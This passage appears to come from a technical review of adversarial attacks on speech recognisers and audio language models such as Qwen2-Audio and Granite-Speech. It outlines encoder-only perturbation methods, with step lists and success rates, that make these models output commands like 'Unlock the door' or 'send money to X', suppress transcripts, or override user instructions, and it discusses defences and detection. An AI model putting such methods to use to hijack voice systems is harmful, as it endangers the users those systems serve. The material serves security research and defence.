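If a learned prior makes a recogniser harder to attack, a network with a decoder should resist attacks better than one that uses only CTC, which has a much weaker internal language model. Olivier and Raj also compared the two kinds of network under white-box attack in their earlier study of transferred attacks. They removed the decoders from two recognisers and read the transcripts directly from the encoders with CTC. They used no external language model.

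| Network | Targeted success with decoder | SNR | Targeted success with CTC only | SNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 66% | 14 dB | 91% | 23 dB |
| Transformer | 100% | 37 dB | 100% | 40 dB |

Both versions with a decoder needed louder perturbations. Olivier and Raj caution that this may simply be because the decoder makes the network deeper. In a deep network, gradients can be a poor guide to which changes in the audio would help the attack, so it may fail even though a suitable perturbation exists. They see some support for this in the transformer result, because Carlini and Wagner's attack, which is particularly good at getting around such problems, succeeded on every recording.

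In *Hear No Evil*, Das and Chau (2022) ran a similar comparison using one encoder with two output stages, or heads, one CTC and the other an attention decoder. They attacked about 1,000 Common Voice recordings, using greedy decoding and again no external language model. The table gives the WER against the attacker's target, so a high value means the recogniser resisted the attack.

| Heads that produced the transcript | After 500 steps (%) | After 2,000 steps (%) |
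|---|---|---|
| CTC, trained alone | 37.5 | 7.1 |
| Decoder, trained alone | 93.4 | 49.8 |
| CTC and decoder, equal weights | 61.6 | 20.4 |
| Decoder only, after joint training with CTC | 100.0 | 63.3 |
| Decoder only, after joint training with CTC and an accent classifier | 100.7 | 67.0 |

The decoder's learned prior may account for some of the large gap between it and CTC, because Das and Chau took their targets from a generator of "lorem ipsum", the pseudo-Latin filler used in page layouts. A decoder trained on English would find such text very improbable, whereas a CTC head would hardly penalise it. The experiment may therefore have tested the prior under unusually favourable conditions. An attacker who wanted "unlock the front door" would not face the same resistance, and the study includes no English targets for comparison.

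The number of attack steps may also explain part of the gap. Between 1,500 and 2,000 steps, the error for the decoder was still falling quickly, from 57.6% to 49.8%, while the error for CTC had nearly levelled off. More steps would probably have narrowed the gap, which fits the caution about depth. Adding an accent classifier during training, a task unrelated to predicting text, also made the jointly trained decoder slightly harder to attack.

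These results also qualify the experiment on TED talks, in which adding CTC scores reduced errors under an attack on the decoder alone. When Das and Chau attacked the decoder and the CTC head together, adding CTC scores made the recogniser much easier to control.

### Large language models that take audio

Qwen2-Audio, an open model from 2024, joins the encoder of Whisper large-v3 to Qwen-7B, a language model with about seven billion parameters. A small adapter converts the encoder's vectors into the form that Qwen-7B uses for words. The user adds a written instruction, such as "Transcribe the speech", and Qwen-7B writes the answer. The language model's prior comes from far more text than any speech dataset contains.

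An attacker can ignore all of this and work on the encoder. Ziv, Lapid and Sipper (2025), in *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder*, assumed that the attacker has the encoder, which is often public, but not the language model. Their method works as follows:

1. Synthesise a voice speaking the target command and record the encoder's output for it.
2. Add one perturbation to many different recordings and compare the encoder's output, frame by frame, with its output for the command.
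3. Use the gradient to make the two more similar, for 30,000 steps, while keeping every sample of the perturbation below 2% of full scale.

The targets were "Hey Qwen", "Unlock the door" and "I will delete your data". The perturbations also worked on new recordings. Averaged over three datasets, the success rate was between 72.8% and 92.6%, depending on the target.

These perturbations were computed without Qwen-7B, but it still output the attacker's command most of the time. This is unsurprising if the attack works as intended, because the language model then receives nearly the same vectors as it would if someone had really said "Unlock the door", which is a fluent sentence with nothing to correct.

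In *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World*, Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues (2025) used the gradients of the whole Qwen2-Audio model to compute two- and four-second noises that it transcribes as commands, including "Hey Qwen, send money to X". Each noise succeeded in all ten runs. This is a weak test of the prior, since the noises contained no speech for the language model to restore. When played from a laptop and recorded on a phone, the noises failed completely at first. They succeeded every time once the researchers computed them to withstand time shifts, extra noise and missing frequencies.

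The operator of a speech language model can also try to defend it by giving it instructions, which was not possible with earlier recognisers. Sadasivan and colleagues told Qwen2-Audio to ignore background noise, but the attack with "Hey Qwen" as its target still succeeded every time. Compressing and restoring the recorded audio with a neural codec blocked the attack at every setting, though the attack had not been adapted to the codec.

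In *Universal Acoustic Adversarial Attacks for Flexible Control of Speech-LLMs*, Ma, Qian and colleagues (2025) tried to make the model return an empty transcript. They computed a short sound that can be added before any recording to make the model more likely to produce the end-of-transcript token first. They tested it on Qwen2-Audio and on Granite-Speech, an IBM model that combines a different encoder with an eight-billion-parameter language model. The table gives the share of LibriSpeech recordings that produced an empty output.

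| Model | Length of sound | Greedy search (%) | Beam search, width 5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 1.6 s | 95.5 | 95.8 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 3.2 s | 100.0 | 99.9 |
| Granite-Speech | 1.6 s | 74.0 | 17.3 |
| Granite-Speech | 3.2 s | 98.5 | 46.0 |
| Granite-Speech | 6.4 s | 100.0 | 81.1 |

Beam search gave Granite-Speech some protection, which Ma and colleagues attribute to a setting that favours longer texts, like the word bonus in shallow fusion. This setting happens to work against this particular attack, so knowledge of English was probably not the reason for the protection. The drawback is that with the 3.2-second sound, the model sometimes invented phrases and repeated them, so its non-empty outputs averaged about 30 words, compared with about 18 without an attack.

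The same method can override the user's instruction. One such sound made Qwen2-Audio transcribe the English when the instruction was to translate it into French. The WER was 6.3%, compared with 5.2% for its normal transcription.

### Fluent errors and endless ones

A strong decoder rarely produces non-words such as "uvssin", which would alert the reader to an error. Sadasivan and colleagues also computed untargeted noise that pushes the encoder's output away from its normal values. With this noise in the background, Qwen2-Audio transcribed "A man on the well" as "Easier said than done", and "Peter, crouching in the front seat, saw nothing" as "Peter, look at the front of this dino".

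Ordinary noise can have a similar effect. In another of their examples, random noise in the room turned "his hermitage" into "a temporary shelter". The two phrases sound nothing alike but mean almost the same, so the replacement must have come largely from the language model. An n-gram model in a CTC recogniser could hardly produce this error, because the acoustic score of "a temporary shelter" would be far too low.

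These examples are all successful attacks, so they do not show how often the attack works. With the noise limited to 10% of full scale, the average WER was 55%, compared with 21% for random noise of the same loudness. At 1%, the averages were 28% and 21%. These rates use the model's own transcripts of the clean recordings as the reference, and they varied greatly between recordings.

The decoder's probabilities may reveal an attack that is not apparent from the transcript. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log probability per token, so a value near 1 means that the model was almost certain of every token it wrote. Sadasivan and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the perplexity of the output was higher than for 99% of clean recordings. By that measure, the louder adversarial noise succeeded 62.75% of the time and the quieter noise 15.45%. A defender could use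 the same threshold to detect attacks, with one false alarm per hundred clean recordings. Random noise would also exceed the threshold, in 17% of cases at the louder level and 6% at the quieter level. The threshold would be of little use against their targeted attack, which minimises the perplexity of the attacker's sentence.

Decoders can also stop following the audio without any attack. Keung, Niu and colleagues (2020), in *Attentional Speech Recognition Models Misbehave on Out-of-Domain Utterances*, trained a recogniser on audiobooks and tested it on 39,323 clips of everyday British conversation. For 170 of them it produced at least 200 characters, often the same syllable over and over. Kaldi, trained on the same audiobooks, never did this. Widening the beam or changing the weight of the external language model had no effect on the repetitions, so an external language model seems unable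 to correct a decoder in this state. Cutting off transcripts that were much longer than a separate network predicted removed all but ten of the overlong transcripts, without adding errors on audiobooks.

### Why the effect of the learned prior is unknown

None of these experiments isolates the effect of the prior. Whisper and the SpeechBrain transformer also differ in their training data, and larger versions of Whisper have different encoders from smaller ones. Adding a decoder to a CTC encoder adds depth as well as a language model. The studies of Qwen2-Audio and Granite-Speech include no version of either system without its language model, and such a version could not produce a transcript.

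The subtraction method described by Peyghan and colleagues would allow a more direct test. Researchers could attack Whisper and decode the attacked audio with several values of s, from zero up to the point where ordinary transcription suffers. If Whisper transcribed the attacker's sentence less accurately as s increased, the internal prior must have been helping the attacker. Researchers would need to compute a new attack for each value, as with the language-model weight in Kaldi, and use both likely and unlikely target sentences.

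Another test could use the perturbations from Ziv and colleagues, which depend only on the encoder. Whisper large-v3 and Qwen2-Audio have encoders of the same design, so the same altered recordings could test both Whisper's own decoder and Qwen-7B. This would compare a modest language prior with a very strong one on similar acoustic evidence, provided that Qwen2-Audio's later training did not change its encoder much. No published study seems to have run either test.

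### Choosing a transcript and rewriting it

A separate language model avoids this problem because an operator can leave it out. The recogniser first produces a list of its best candidate transcripts, called an n-best list. Rescoring then picks the candidate with the highest combined score from the recogniser and the language model. If the list contains only "turn the right off" and "turn the light off", rescoring can pick either but cannot produce any other transcript.

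In generative correction, the language model receives the list, or only the top candidate, with an instruction to write the correct transcript. It might output "turn the lights off", which was not on the list. Because the output doesn't have to come from the list, it can be worse than every candidate, but it can also be better, as the survey *When Large Language Models Meet Speech* (2025) points out. Peyghan and colleagues rate the robustness of fusion as high, rescoring as medium to high, and correction as low to medium.

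*Can Generative Large Language Models Perform ASR Error Correction?* (2023) tested ChatGPT in this role, with either one worked example in the prompt or none. Results since then have been mixed, even on ordinary errors. *Can Large Language Models Reliably Correct Errors in Low-Resource ASR?* (2026) used recordings in West Frisian, a minority language in the Netherlands. The recogniser alone had a WER of 13.5%, and always choosing the best of its top five candidates would have lowered this to 9.6%. The language model Qwen3 raised it to 14.7% when choosing from the list and to between 13.8% and 14.4% when rewriting. Qwen3 was presumably trained on little Frisian, so its prior fits the language badly.

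Fang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Hallucinations, More Verification*, had more success with GPT-4o, a large language model from OpenAI, in English and Mandarin. They gave it only the recogniser's top transcript and surrounded the correction with checks:

1. GPT-4o looks for an error. If it finds none, the transcript stays as it is.
2. Otherwise it locates the wrong word, considers its pronunciation, lists words that sound similar and picks the one that fits the context. In "he wanted to bread a new generation of bakers", this leads to "breed".
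3. A final check confirms that the answer has the right format and that no step is missing. If it fails, the original transcript stays.

On the harder LibriSpeech test set, the results were as follows:

| Decoding | WER before (%) | WER after (%) | Inserted words before (%) | Inserted words after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention decoder | 8.79 | 8.32 | 0.96 | 1.12 |
| Attention decoder rescores CTC candidates | 8.77 | 8.38 | 0.90 | 1.26 |
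| CTC, greedy | 9.52 | 8.45 | 0.93 | 1.20 |
| CTC, prefix beam search | 9.50 | 8.41 | 0.95 | 1.22 |

The correction helped most with CTC and nearly removed the difference between the decoding methods. It also raised the share of expected nouns that appeared in the transcript, from 86.9% to 90.1% with greedy CTC. But inserted words became 17% to 40% more common, depending on the decoding method, even with all the checks in place.

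### Corrections that nobody spoke

Without the checks, GPT-4o introduced more errors than it removed. Fang and colleagues list examples in which the model was told only to correct the text. Given "where is the nist hotel", it replied that it could not answer the question. It continued an unfinished sentence from a novel with a line of dialogue that was not in the recording, and it returned nothing for another sentence.

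The changes that are hardest to notice are probably the most dangerous. GPT-4o changed "it must remember be one or the other" to "It must be remembered to be one or the other". The original transcript was probably right, with "remember" as an aside, and the correction reads more smoothly but changes the meaning. GPT-4o also changed "hask" in "to their hask capacity" to "task", when the speaker more likely said "highest".

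With an n-gram model, the acoustic score limits how far the output can differ from the audio. A corrector that receives only text has no such limit, because it can check a guess against the letters of the transcript but not against the recording.

### What correction might do to attacked audio

Nobody seems to have published a test of large-language-model correction on adversarial audio. The closest study found is *Investigating Training Strategies and Model Robustness of Low-Rank Adaptation for Language Modeling* (2024), which altered the text of n-best lists to make a rescoring model more robust. These alterations may not resemble the errors an attack causes. The following discussion is therefore inferred from the experiments on other priors.

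A corrector that receives only the top transcript should have one advantage over shallow fusion. It never receives the acoustic margin, so an attacker gains nothing by widening it. The corrector's input is "Turn the right off" whether the recogniser scored "right" slightly or far above the alternatives. An isolated error in an otherwise intact sentence would then be easy to repair, however strongly the attack had favoured it. Rescoring lacks this advantage because it keeps the recogniser's scores.

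A large language model should also recover more of a heavily damaged transcript than an n-gram model, since it can use the whole sentence and has learned something about which spellings sound alike. One of the camouflage transcripts ends "an you must hell uvssin with lo". A good corrector might well recover "and you must tell us" from this, which would weaken the camouflage for people who rely on it for privacy. It might equally produce a fluent sentence with a different meaning, and an eavesdropper could not tell which had happened.

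Correction should not help against a successful targeted attack. A transcript such as "Unlock the front door" contains no error to find, so the first check in Fang and colleagues' method would pass it unchanged. An n-best list would hardly help, because its candidates usually differ in only a few words and are unlikely to include the speaker's sentence. If the attack has transferred only partly and the transcript reads "we must leave the hows tonight", a corrector would complete the attacker's sentence, probably more reliably than the n-gram model did on wav2vec 2.0.

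Giving the corrector some access to the sound might reduce the invented text. *Denoising GER* (2025) describes a design for noisy speech that gives the language model the encoder's vectors along with the candidates. The vectors would let it detect when a fluent guess does not match the recording. Under attack, however, they would also carry the perturbation's effect, which would expose the corrector to the same encoder attacks as Qwen2-Audio.

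Attackers can use large language models too, as Xie and colleagues did to forecast a speaker's next words. An attacker with access to the corrector could also feed it many target sentences as text, without computing any audio, and keep those it leaves unchanged.
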